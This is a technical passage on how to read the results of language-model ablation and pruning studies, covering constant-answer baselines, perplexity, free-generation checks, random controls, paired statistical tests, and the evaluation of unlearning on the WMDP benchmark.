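The variance weights each token by its probability in the intact model. T is the temperature, which is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, so only differences between the tokens' logit changes matter.

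Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 20.0 and 19.5, which give them probabilities of 62% and 38%. If damage lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, the probabilities swap. The cosine similarity between the old and new logits is 0.9997, but between the old and new probabilities it is 0.89. The KL divergence is 0.12, whether computed exactly or with the approximation.

The softmax can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes the order of the tokens, so greedy decoding picks the same token from the logits as from the probabilities. In the example, the two tokens had already swapped places in the logits. With greedy decoding, the result depends on how close the top tokens' logits are and on what the model generates after the first different choice.

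He and colleagues also found that, with eight attention layers removed, Qwen's output was most similar to the intact model's at the first step, when both models had the same prompt. The similarity dropped sharply once they had generated different tokens. Letter scoring misses this drop because it stops after the first step. It also compares only the few tokens that are answer letters. In most cases these letters weren't among the model's most probable tokens, where the probabilities changed most, and pruning often didn't change their order.

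### Answers a model can choose but not write

*The Benchmark Illusion* compares open generation with multiple choice on the same questions. The main experiment tested Qwen3-8B on 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a multilingual question set that provides a passage to answer each question from. In the open version, the model wrote up to 32 tokens with greedy decoding, and its answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. In the multiple-choice version, the evaluator compared the likelihood of the reference answer with those of three answers to other questions. Half of the model's weights were then removed with Wanda, a pruning method.

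After pruning, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, and open-ended accuracy, measured on half of the questions, fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model got about 28% right in multiple choice but wrong in the open-ended format. This share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It hardly changed when the wrong options were spelled similarly to the correct answer.

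For the questions that the pruned model got right only in multiple choice, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. For questions that even the intact model had failed, the median rank was 17. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so the model can fail to produce the correct answer even when that answer's first token has dropped only slightly from rank 1.

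Broader decoding recovered some of these answers. When the model sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was correct for 57.0% of the questions before pruning and 56.3% after. With beam search, which kept the five most promising continuations instead of one, accuracy fell by 2.9 points after pruning.

Ten attempts give any model more chances, and only an evaluator who knows the answer can pick out the correct one. A fairer comparison uses only the questions each model missed with greedy decoding. Sampling recovered 31.4% of these for the pruned model and 19.5% for the intact one. The pruned model's rate was 59% in Swahili but 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where more of the loss may be real. Adding one solved example to the prompt also reduced the gap between the intact and pruned models, from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili, though the example may have helped partly by showing the expected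 form of the answer.

Some of the lost answers may have been correct. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". *The Benchmark Illusion* presents the second answer as incorrect, but 1427 is in the 15th century. The pruned model's answer was only less precise, and scoring by match to the reference wording can't separate that from an error. The experiment is also a limited test of knowledge, because the prompt included passages and the model had to find the answer there and write it down rather than recall it.

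The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, where 38.7% and 49.6% of the answers survived only in multiple choice. But in the smaller Qwen3 models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as open accuracy, so those models seem to have lost the answers themselves. According to the study, options provide clues to wording and format, so choosing the right one doesn't prove that the model recognises it. The study's evidence comes mainly from heavy pruning and short answers, and it does not identify which weights caused the drop in rank.

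### Removing layers from models that have to reason

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models on GSM8K (mathematics word problems), HumanEval+ (writing short programs, which the evaluator runs) and XSUM (summarising news articles). Removing certain layers sharply lowered the mathematics and code scores, but the summaries stayed mostly stable unless the model's writing broke down altogether. The sensitive layers differed between models and tasks.

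Broken text explained only part of the damage. Near the sharpest drops in task scores for Qwen and Llama, the writing remained largely intact. By contrast, removing layer 24 from Mistral steeply increased repetition but didn't lower the task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

The fluent answers contained specific errors. In one problem, the model had to multiply 32 chickens by 6 eggs a day and then by 7 days, which gives 1,344. The pruned model wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 and that 364 × 7 is 2,448, both of which are wrong. To test arithmetic separately, Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy on these questions too, so the mistakes didn't come only from writing long answers. Removing layer 23 from Qwen produced many more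 unbalanced brackets in its code.

They also removed about a quarter of the layers and retrained the models on answers written by the unpruned versions. In the best result for writing tasks, Llama kept 63% of its original writing score and 90% of its multiple-choice score. These ratios again include points from guessing. On OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, the retrained model scored 26.0%, which is one point above chance but counts as keeping 77% of the original score. Subtracting the chance level from the original and retrained scores on all seven multiple-choice tests lowers the 90% to about 76%. Writing still loses more of its score, but the gap is about half as large.

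### Models that reach the answer but don't stop

Nguyen and colleagues sampled four outputs for each problem. They counted an output as unfinished if the model had not ended it within 16,384 tokens, and as correct only if the model committed to a final answer. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on hard mathematics problems that it had solved before pruning.

| Weights removed | Correct | Finished but wrong | Unfinished |
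|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

Almost all the additional failures at 60% were unfinished outputs. Of the unfinished outputs on this benchmark, 41.4% already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. Nguyen and colleagues found these answers with rules that match phrases such as "thus the answer", and the results agreed with those of a language model judge in 96% of 250 cases.

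With 60% of its weights removed, the model often failed to reach the end of its own solutions, but teacher forcing gave little sign of this. When the researchers fed it the intact model's solutions, it still gave the marker that ends the reasoning a probability of 0.92 at the right place. This probability collapsed only when 70% of the weights were removed, falling to 0.04.

The share of unfinished outputs depends on the length limit. On AIME-25, a set of competition problems, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens cut this share from 42.5% to 12.5% for the model with half its weights removed. Accuracy barely changed, so the extra length rarely led to a correct answer.

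Failure to stop may also explain less of the lost accuracy than these counts suggest, because a model that states the correct answer in its working wouldn't necessarily have chosen it as its final answer. A larger version of the model, with 14 billion parameters and 60% of its weights removed, averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 71.9% for the intact model. Making it stop after a set number of tokens and give an answer raised the average only to 45.7%. Adding a vector to the residual stream to make the model more likely to finish raised it to 47.1%.

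Accuracy in free generation depends on whether the evaluator accepts correct answers in outputs that never finish. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed feed-forward neurons from mathematics and coding models and had them generate up to 1,024 tokens with greedy decoding. They counted a "trap" when a model didn't produce its end token or fell into a repetitive loop, but accepted a correct answer that came before the loop. With 30% of these neurons removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended in a trap 99.7% of the time but was correct on 68.7% of the problems. If they had accepted only finished outputs, its score would have been below 1%.

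A low trap rate doesn't mean the model works, either. With 35% of the neurons removed, the 7-billion-parameter coding model ended in a trap only 13% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 43.3%.

### Checking the output

To use free generation in an ablation, the evaluator runs the intact and damaged models on the same prompts, with the same decoding settings and length limit, and saves every output. Five measurements cover the failures described above:

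- Task correctness, by a rule that the evaluator fixes in advance, including what happens to a correct answer followed by a loop.
- The share of outputs that are empty or contain no answer that the scoring program can find.
- Repetition within an output, such as the share of its four-word sequences (4-grams) that have already occurred in it.
- The share of outputs that reach the length limit.
- The faults that a person finds in a random sample, without knowing which model wrote each output. A fault that affects 5% of outputs has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 50.

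Self-BLEU, which Shrestha and colleagues also report, measures how much the wording of different outputs overlaps. It detects a model that writes the same fluent sentence in reply to every prompt, which is the equivalent of a constant answer and which measuring repetition within each output would miss.

All these figures need to be compared with the intact model's values. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B, even when intact, finished only 39% of its AIME-25 answers within the limit.

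A weak detector can make a damaged model look healthy. Arora and colleagues tested three pruned models on BoolQ and used their evaluation library, AuditKIT, to check for degenerate output. All three models kept 100% of the unpruned model's score on this check, including the one that kept only 41% of the score for correct answers. The check flagged an output only if it contained three identical words in a row, so an empty output passed. The eight-token limit on outputs also left little room for repetition. Arora and colleagues call the check a coarse signal.

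The table applies this check and three of the others to invented answers to a yes/no question, with the same limit of eight tokens.

| Output | Three identical words in a row | Answer found | Repeated 4-grams | Reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | no | yes | none | no |
| (empty) | no | no | none | no |
| "the answer is the answer is the answer" | no | no | 40% | yes |
| "yes yes yes yes yes yes yes yes" | yes | yes | 80% | yes |
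| "Yes, the passage says that the river" | no | yes | none | yes |

The three-word check flags only the fourth output, which contains an answer, and misses the two that contain no answer. The limit cut off the last output, which is a normal reply, so the share of outputs that reach such a low limit is a poor measure of damage.

### When the format or the decoding is at fault

A model can also score poorly in free generation because of how the evaluator reads its answers. Arora and colleagues had Llama-2-13B classify 100 film reviews from SST-2. It scored 58% when its whole output had to match the label, and 91% when a program extracted the label from the text. If an ablation only makes a model wordier, strict matching can produce a similar drop. Rescoring the saved outputs with a more lenient program shows how much of the drop comes from the format.

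Decoding settings can lower a score in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues tried to stop loops by forbidding the model to repeat long word sequences. For the 14-billion-parameter model with half its weights removed, this raised the share of finished outputs on programming problems from 75.8% to 80.3%, but accuracy fell from 62.4% to 46.6%. Correct code often requires repetition, so a rule that suppresses loops can also block the right answer.

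## How are the measures read together in a real ablation?

Borobia and colleagues ablated two small hybrid models and used multiple-choice accuracy, perplexity, a free-generation test and random controls. We can use their study to see how these measures work together, although it lacks a count of how often each damaged model chose each letter.

Borobia and colleagues wanted to know whether hybrid models, which have both attention and a more efficient mechanism, use both. Other researchers had found that transformers converted into hybrids after training often bypass the more efficient mechanism. The two models in this study had both mechanisms from the start.

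### Two models and four ablations

In Falcon-H1-0.5B, Borobia and colleagues zeroed the output of either the state-space pathway or the attention pathway in every block, so both ablations remove the same number of components at the same depths. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, they skipped either the 18 linear-attention layers or the 6 full-attention layers, so the first ablation removes three times as many layers as the second.

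They tested the models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, 2,000 from HellaSwag, 299 from ARC-Challenge, 790 from TruthfulQA and 100 problems from GSM8K, where the model has to write out its solution. They also measured perplexity on WikiText-2. The benchmark columns show accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Disabled | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Perplexity | Increase in perplexity |
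|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | nothing | 48.9 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 28.5 | 35 | 7.6 | |
| Qwen | linear attention | 25.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 23.0 | 0 | 268,337 | 35,200-fold |
| Qwen | full attention | 21.4 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 0 | 625 | 82-fold |
| Falcon | nothing | 56.8 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 40 | 5.6 | |
| Falcon | state-space model | 22.4 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 3 | 295 | 53-fold |
| Falcon | attention | 22.8 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 22.7 | 0 | 17.7 | 3.2-fold |

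On MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, all four ablations seem to do about the same damage. But in Qwen, perplexity rises over 400 times as much when linear attention is removed as when full attention is removed.

Borobia and colleagues conclude that both models use both pathways. The drops in score support this, because removing a pathway that contributes nothing would leave the scores unchanged. Mean ablation would strengthen the evidence, since some of the damage from zero ablation may be spoofing.

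### Are the low MMLU scores constant answers?

Three of the four damaged models score below 25% on MMLU. To judge whether this is bad luck, we need the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score. For a model with a true accuracy of p on n questions, it is

> standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

A random guesser's score on 2,000 four-option questions has a standard error of 0.97 percentage points. A model that always answers A scores 22.9% on all of MMLU. If the 2,000 questions are a random sample, its score on them has a standard error of 0.94 points, because the share of questions whose answer is A varies from sample to sample. The table gives each score's distance from both baselines.

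| Ablation | MMLU score | Distance from chance (25%) | Distance from "always A" (22.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without linear attention | 25.0% | 0.0 standard errors | +2.2 standard errors |
| Qwen without full attention | 21.4% | −3.7 | −1.6 |
| Falcon without its state-space model | 22.4% | −2.7 | −0.5 |
| Falcon without attention | 22.8% | −2.3 | −0.1 |

A random guesser would score 21.4% or less only about once in 10,000 tests. All three low scores fit "always A" better than guessing, which suggests that these models answered A most of the time.

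If the three models received the same 2,000 questions, they can't all have answered A every time, because their scores would then be identical. The two Falcon scores differ by about 8 questions, and Qwen's score is about 20 questions below the lower of them. At most one of the models can have always answered A, though the others may have come close.

The scores aren't enough to settle the matter, because it is unknown how often each letter is the correct answer in this subset, and Borobia and colleagues don't report the models' predictions. They have published their code and random seeds, so another researcher could repeat the ablations and record which letters the models choose.

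Removing full attention lowers Qwen's MMLU score by 27.5 points, and removing linear attention lowers it by 23.9. If the suspicion is right, the difference may only reflect which letters the damaged models output most often.

The ARC-Challenge scores can't distinguish chance from always answering A, because 299 questions are too few. The standard error is about 2.5 points, and all four scores lie within 1.6 standard errors of both chance and the 22.6% that always answering A would score. Separating these two baselines by even two standard errors would take about 1,300 questions.

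### HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and GSM8K

Without attention, Qwen scores 34.1% on HellaSwag and Falcon scores 36.9%. These scores are 9 and 12 standard errors above chance, so the models must be responding to something in the text. Without linear attention or the state-space model, the scores are less than two standard errors above chance.

Borobia and colleagues suggest that commonsense reasoning depends more on the pathway that uses less compute than on attention. But a model can do well on HellaSwag by choosing natural-sounding endings, and in both models the ablation with the lower perplexity also has the higher HellaSwag score. The models without attention may therefore score higher because they kept more of their general ability to predict text. Testing the intact models without the passages would show how much of the 34.1% and 36.9% could come from the endings alone.

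Removing Falcon's state-space model raises its TruthfulQA score from 22.3% to 26.3%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the damaged model may be less confident in misleading answers. A simpler explanation is that the intact model was already close to guessing. The increase is only about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. A benchmark can't measure what an ablation removes if the intact model already scores near chance, so the damaged models' apparent robustness on TruthfulQA is not evidence that they kept any ability.

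Guessing rarely gives a correct answer on GSM8K, because the model has to produce a number. If a model gets 0 out of 100 problems right, its true accuracy is probably below 3%. But we can't tell from the score whether the model made arithmetic errors, repeated itself or wrote nothing, and these failures would support different conclusions about the component.

### What perplexity adds

Without linear attention, Qwen has a perplexity of 268,337, which is worse than uniform guessing. Uniform guessing gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is about 152,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B and would still be below 268,337 even if Qwen3.5's vocabulary had 250,000. The damaged model's 25.0% on MMLU is therefore part of a general breakdown.

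Falcon without attention has a perplexity of only 17.7, far too low for a model that makes no use of context in ordinary text, but its MMLU score is also at the floor. To answer with a letter, the model must match an option in the prompt to its label, and attention is well suited to retrieving such details. Borobia and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small proportion of full-attention layers greatly improved recall in hybrid models. Falcon may therefore still contain the information needed for some answers but be unable to produce the right letter. Scoring the text of each option instead of its letter would test this.

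The perplexities of 625 and 295 are harder to interpret without the frequency-only baseline for the same text and tokeniser.

In Falcon, perplexity rises much more without the state-space model than without attention. Both ablations remove the same number of components at the same depths, so neither factor can explain the difference. The result is good evidence that setting the state-space output to zero harms Falcon's predictions of ordinary text more than removing attention does. In Qwen, the corresponding difference has another possible explanation, which the random controls help reveal.

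### What the random controls show

Borobia and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen layers as in each ablation. Qwen's average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 19.9% when they removed 18 random layers, using three random sets, and 20.2% when they removed the 18 linear-attention layers. When they removed six layers, the average was 20.6% for random layers and 21.0% for full-attention layers.

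The first version of *Functional Component Ablation Reveals Specialization Patterns in Hybrid Language Model Architectures* concluded that accuracy depends mainly on how many layers are missing, not on their type. But a model that scores 25% on each multiple-choice benchmark and zero on GSM8K averages 20%. Removing either type of layer had reduced the model to this floor, so accuracy could no longer show a difference between them.

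Perplexity can still show one. Borobia and colleagues measured it for five random sets of each size.

| Layers removed from Qwen | Perplexity after targeted removal | Mean perplexity after random removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 268,337 | 1,748,920 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 625 | 41,154 | 66 |

The first version of the paper interprets these ratios as a sign that attention is much more redundant than linear attention. But the mean perplexity of 41,154 for removing six random layers comes almost entirely from a single trial, which reached 204,370. The other four trials averaged about 350, lower than the 625 for removing the six full-attention layers, so removing random layers typically did less damage.

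Averaging the losses instead of the perplexities stops one trial from dominating. If we use 350 for each of the other four trials, the average loss is

> (ln 204,370 + 4 × ln 350) / 5 = 7.13

This corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,250, twice the 625 for removing attention instead of 66 times as much.

The extreme trial removed layer 0, the model's first layer. This layer changes the token vectors by almost twice their length, compared with about half their length for an average layer. It uses linear attention, so removing all the linear-attention layers removes it, while removing the full-attention layers leaves it in place. Losing layer 0 might therefore explain much of the difference between perplexities of 268,337 and 625. To test this, researchers could remove the other 17 linear-attention layers and keep layer 0. They could also compare removing the six full-attention layers with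 removing random sets of six linear-attention layers that exclude layer 0.

For 18 layers, both perplexities are above the chance level, so the 6.5-fold difference is little evidence of how much information the models have lost.

The same extreme trial affects a comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer. Removing six random layers raised the transformer's mean perplexity about 641,000-fold and the hybrid's about 5,400-fold. Borobia and colleagues suggest the hybrid's remaining mechanism partly compensates for the missing layers, but say this needs testing in other models. The transformer's individual results would show whether its mean also depends on a few trials that removed an essential layer.

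More random sets would make such comparisons more reliable. A component that is no more important than a random set of the same size still has a 1/(m + 1) chance of doing more damage than all m random sets. That chance is 25% with three sets, 17% with five, and 5% with 19.

### Random heads and other controls

A random control is much more informative when the damaged models stay above the floor. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads for those that matter most for mathematics. Setting the top five to zero lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% by an average of 40.6 points, while setting five random heads to zero lowered it by 6.0 points. Removing the mathematics heads lowered the average score on HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU by only 1.0 point, so the damage was fairly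 specific to mathematics.

Random sets of heads can also contain an essential component. Bair and colleagues found three heads in the first two layers of this model whose individual removal damaged many tasks. A random set of five heads has about a 1.5% chance of including one of them. A few trials will usually miss all three, but a trial that includes one can change the average greatly, which is another reason to report every trial separately.

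The random set should also have the same mix of component types as the set being tested. Li and Subramani studied circuits, which are sets of components that an automatic method selects as important for a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, feed-forward blocks make up only about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set chosen without regard to type would consist almost entirely of attention heads, so they matched the numbers of heads and blocks to those in the circuit.

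They also compared each task's circuit with the circuits of other tasks. With one selection method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Removing components can therefore do more damage than removing a random control, even if those components are not specific to the task.

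### How much the replacement value matters

Borobia and colleagues used only zero as a replacement value in Falcon. Two studies of transformers suggest that replacing a component's output with its average often gives similar results. When Bair and colleagues did this to the five mathematics heads, GSM8K accuracy fell by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 when they used zero. On a set of arithmetic questions, the drops were 55.4 points with the average and 60.2 with zero.

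Li and Subramani repeated their ablations with averages calculated from altered task prompts. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of individual neurons.

These results seem to conflict with Li and Janson's finding that the best constant usually did far less damage than zero in GPT-2. But the mean isn't the best constant, and it can also disrupt later layers. Li and Janson also measured how far the predictions moved, which can change a lot without affecting accuracy. Agreement between zero and mean ablation is some evidence that the damage comes from lost information, but it doesn't prove that all of it does. Neither of the two newer studies tested a state-space pathway, so Falcon needs its own comparison.

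### Removing a component in steps

If removing a whole pathway reduces the score to its lowest level, removing part of it may be more informative. Borobia and colleagues disabled each Falcon pathway in the early, middle or late third of the blocks and tested the model on 50 GSM8K problems. All values are accuracies in per cent.

| Disabled in Falcon | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
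| Nothing | 56.8 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 40 |
| State-space model, early | 25.5 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 2 |
| State-space model, middle | 45.4 | 59.2 | 45.7 | 28 |
| State-space model, late | 53.8 | 67.6 | 48.5 | 16 |
| Attention, early | 27.8 | 24.4 | 44.2 | 4 |
| Attention, middle | 44.1 | 55.5 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Attention, late | 55.3 | 65.9 | 49.2 | 26 |

Most of the drop in MMLU score comes from the early blocks. The three separate drops for the state-space model add up to 45.7 points, but removing the whole pathway lowers the score by only 34.4 points. The floor at chance probably explains at least part of the difference, because the intact model scores only 31.8 points above it.

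Removing middle attention gives the most informative result. Without it, Falcon still scores 44.1% on MMLU, far above what any constant answer would score, but solves none of the 50 GSM8K problems. Without the middle state-space blocks, its MMLU score is similar, but it solves 14 of the 50. Borobia and colleagues suggest that middle attention is critical for chains of mathematical reasoning. This is plausible, since the model hasn't broken down in general. Reading the saved solutions would show whether it reasons badly or has trouble writing long answers of any kind.

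Removing components one at a time can show whether the damage comes from one component or builds up gradually. In one test, Bair and colleagues removed five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B one after another. GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.5% to 50.4% after the first head, then to 47.8%, 44.7%, 38.9% and 30.1%. The first head accounted for more than half of the total drop. The order of removal can matter, because one head may compensate for another until both are missing.

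Researchers can also weaken a component gradually, multiplying its output by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 before removing it. At each step, they should record the prediction distribution and perplexity as well as accuracy. If the model starts to favour one letter while its perplexity is nearly normal, the collapse is unlikely to be just a side effect of general damage.

### Comparing models on the same questions

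The standard errors above treat each score as a separate sample. When two models answer the same questions, a paired test is usually more sensitive because it uses only the questions on which one model is right and the other is wrong.

Suppose that removing a component leaves a model with 57% on 1,000 questions, while removing a random set leaves it with 60%. If we treat the scores as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose that 50 questions are right only under random removal and 20 are right only under targeted removal. If the two ablations did equal damage, each of these 70 questions would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would then occur only about once in 2,000 tests. This is McNemar's test, and for large samples its statistic is approximately

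> z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. Here z is 30/√70, or about 3.6. If the counts had been 300 and 270, the scores would still differ by 3 points, but z would be only 1.3.

Log-likelihoods are continuous, so they need a different test. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between two models' log-likelihoods on each sentence, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Because it uses ranks, a single extreme value can't dominate the result.

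Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used this test to look for parts of a model that detect ungrammatical sentences. The parts they tested were features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that a separately trained network had identified. Each ungrammatical sentence had a grammatical partner that differed by one word. They disabled the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and compared the effect with that of disabling an equal number of random features on the same sentences.

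In GPT-2, disabling the features selected for subject–verb agreement raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while disabling random features lowered it by 0.021. Disabling the selected features also raised the log-likelihood of the grammatical sentences by 0.229, so most of the effect was unrelated to grammar. Without the measurement on grammatical sentences, the result would look like evidence for a grammar detector.

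Hardy and Padó required an ablation to have a clear effect on ungrammatical sentences, almost no effect on grammatical ones, and a larger effect on the ungrammatical member of each pair. Across 13 types of grammatical error and six models, only one type in one model met all three requirements with statistically significant results. Researchers can therefore call a component specialised only if ablating it has a larger effect than ablating its random control and leaves comparable material unaffected.

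A paired test covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If there is just one random set, even a very small p-value doesn't show that other random sets would give the same result.

### Combining the four checks

Two of Bair and colleagues' ablations show why accuracy on one benchmark isn't enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single head in the second layer lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 23.2%. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, removing a head in the first layer lowered it from 60.4% to 23.7%. Both scores are closer to what a model would get by always answering A than to the 25% expected from random guessing. However, Bair and colleagues describe the smaller model as near random chance and don't report its predictions.

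The larger model had lost much more than its ability to answer MMLU questions. It gave every option an extremely low likelihood, which a forced choice hides. On GSM8K, it often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On a set of programming problems, it gave a constant answer in free generation, writing the same function for recognising prime numbers whatever the problem asked. But its score for finding rhymes hardly changed, so some abilities survived.

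The smaller model lost only 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on HellaSwag, and its ARC-Challenge score rose by 0.4. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head supports a question format rather than a particular subject. ARC-Challenge also tests knowledge, so the drop on MMLU is poor evidence that the head stores facts.

The table shows which conclusions different combinations of results support. The entries for likelihood refer to general text.

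| Accuracy | Predictions | Likelihood | Free generation | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the intact model's | Follow the content of the options | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | These tasks don't need the component, or other components compensate for its loss |
| Near a constant-answer baseline | Mostly one letter | Almost unchanged | Correct answers | The model has kept the knowledge but can't give the right letter |
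| Near a constant-answer baseline | Mostly one letter | Much lower | Empty, repetitive or the same for every prompt | The model has broken down generally, so the score is no evidence about particular knowledge |
| Near chance | Spread over the letters | Almost unchanged | Fluent but wrong | The model has probably lost an ability that the task needs, if matched random controls do less damage |
| Well above the baselines | Follow the content of the options | Slightly lower | Loops or unfinished answers | The damage mainly affects writing long answers |
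| Above chance | The same with and without the question | Any | Any | The model can score without using the question |
| Near the floor even for the intact model | Any | Any | Any | The benchmark can't measure the loss |

Qwen without linear attention most resembles the general breakdown in the third row, although its MMLU score is also consistent with random guessing. Falcon without attention could belong in the second or fourth row. Its perplexity is only moderately higher, but without seeing its predictions and written answers, we can't tell whether it has lost knowledge or the ability to express it.

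A report of an ablation should include:

- the disabled components, the replacement value, and the results with at least one other replacement value;
- the number of questions, the scoring method and the answer key shares of the questions used;
- the prediction table for the intact and damaged models, separately for each subject or prompt;
- the average loss and perplexity on general text, with the vocabulary size and the frequency-only baseline;
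- a sample of written answers, with the decoding settings and length limit;
- the result of every random control and the components it removed;
- a paired comparison between the targeted ablation and the controls on the same questions.

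## What goes wrong when a low score is the desired or suspected result?

In an ablation, researchers read a low score as damage. But in machine unlearning, developers train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and count chance accuracy on questions about it as success. In capability testing, evaluators check whether a model can do something dangerous and take a low score to mean that it can't. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets a low score in both unlearning and capability tests, even if it still has the knowledge.

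### Unlearning and the WMDP test

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy; Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a common test for unlearning. Its four-option questions cover knowledge that could help someone develop weapons or attack computer systems. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores the answers by option letter. Developers hope for accuracy near 25% on WMDP and unchanged accuracy on MMLU.

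Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of each next token in a collection of hazardous documents. A second loss term usually penalises changes to the model's predictions on other text. If this term is too weak, the training damages the whole model, which then scores about 25%, the chance level, on both WMDP and other four-choice tests.

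Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried to tell such cases apart. They applied 12 unlearning methods to four models and compared the effects on three kinds of text: the hazardous target, adjacent text that comes from the same fields but that the model should still handle, and general text from Wikipedia. They made the same comparison with three sets of questions: WMDP for the target; MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security for the adjacent topics; and the rest of MMLU for general knowledge.

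TRIAGE classifies each update by how it changes the model's sensitivity to its own weights. For each weight, the evaluator measures how steeply the loss on a text changes as the weight changes, squares the result and averages it over many texts. This gives a list F with one number per weight. The shift is

> shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

where ‖F‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. If F changes from (3, 4) to (3, 3), the difference has length 1 and the original has length 5, so the shift is 20%. The evaluator calculates the shift separately for target, adjacent and general text, then applies these rules in order:

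- The update is a no-op if all the shifts are below 1.5%.
- It is globally destructive if the shift on general text is above 1% and at least 75% of the larger of the other two.
- It is partially localised if the target shifts more than the adjacent text.
- It is collateral dominant if the adjacent text shifts at least as much as the target.

Ataee and Triantafillou chose the 75% threshold after seeing their results, but no active update on WMDP fell between 66% and 85%, so any threshold in that range gives the same classes. Each class describes a particular run rather than the method used. RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal vectors on hazardous text, was a no-op on one model, partially localised on two and collateral dominant on the fourth.

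The table shows five of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. ATU barely changed the model, so its row approximates the original model's results. The adjacent column pools 410 questions, and the last three columns show perplexity after unlearning as a multiple of perplexity before it.

| Method | Class | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | Adjacent topics | General knowledge | Perplexity, target | Perplexity, adjacent | Perplexity, general |
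|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 69.8% | 44.1% | 68.5% | 65.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMU | Partially localised | 32.9% | 25.9% | 60.0% | 64.7% | 10⁴ | 10² | 1 |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 26.9% | 25.6% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 10⁵ | 10⁵ | 1 |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 64.1% | 39.3% | 64.9% | 64.1% | 10³¹ | 10²⁸ | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 24.7% | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ |

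Gradient ascent and Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, did equally well on WMDP. But gradient ascent eliminated almost all of the model's general-knowledge performance, while Adaptive-RMU lowered that score by about 4 points. Adaptive-RMU also lowered the score on adjacent topics by 23 points, damage that the general-knowledge score didn't reflect. It therefore removed a lot of non-hazardous knowledge too, or at least the model's ability to show it.

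The classes measure something different from these scores. DPO, which trains on preferences between texts, shifted the adjacent text more than twice as much as the target but lowered adjacent accuracy by only about 4 points. Across the 12 methods, the gap between target and adjacent shifts was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore treat a class as a reason for further tests, since a change in sensitivity doesn't prove that knowledge is gone.

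### Signs of a constant answer

Several of the destroyed models probably gave one letter to nearly every question. Llama-3.1-8B got the same scores after gradient ascent as it did after a related method, gradient difference. Both times it answered 314 of 1,273 biology questions and 528 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions correctly. Two independent random guessers would match each other on both counts only about once in 3,700 tries.

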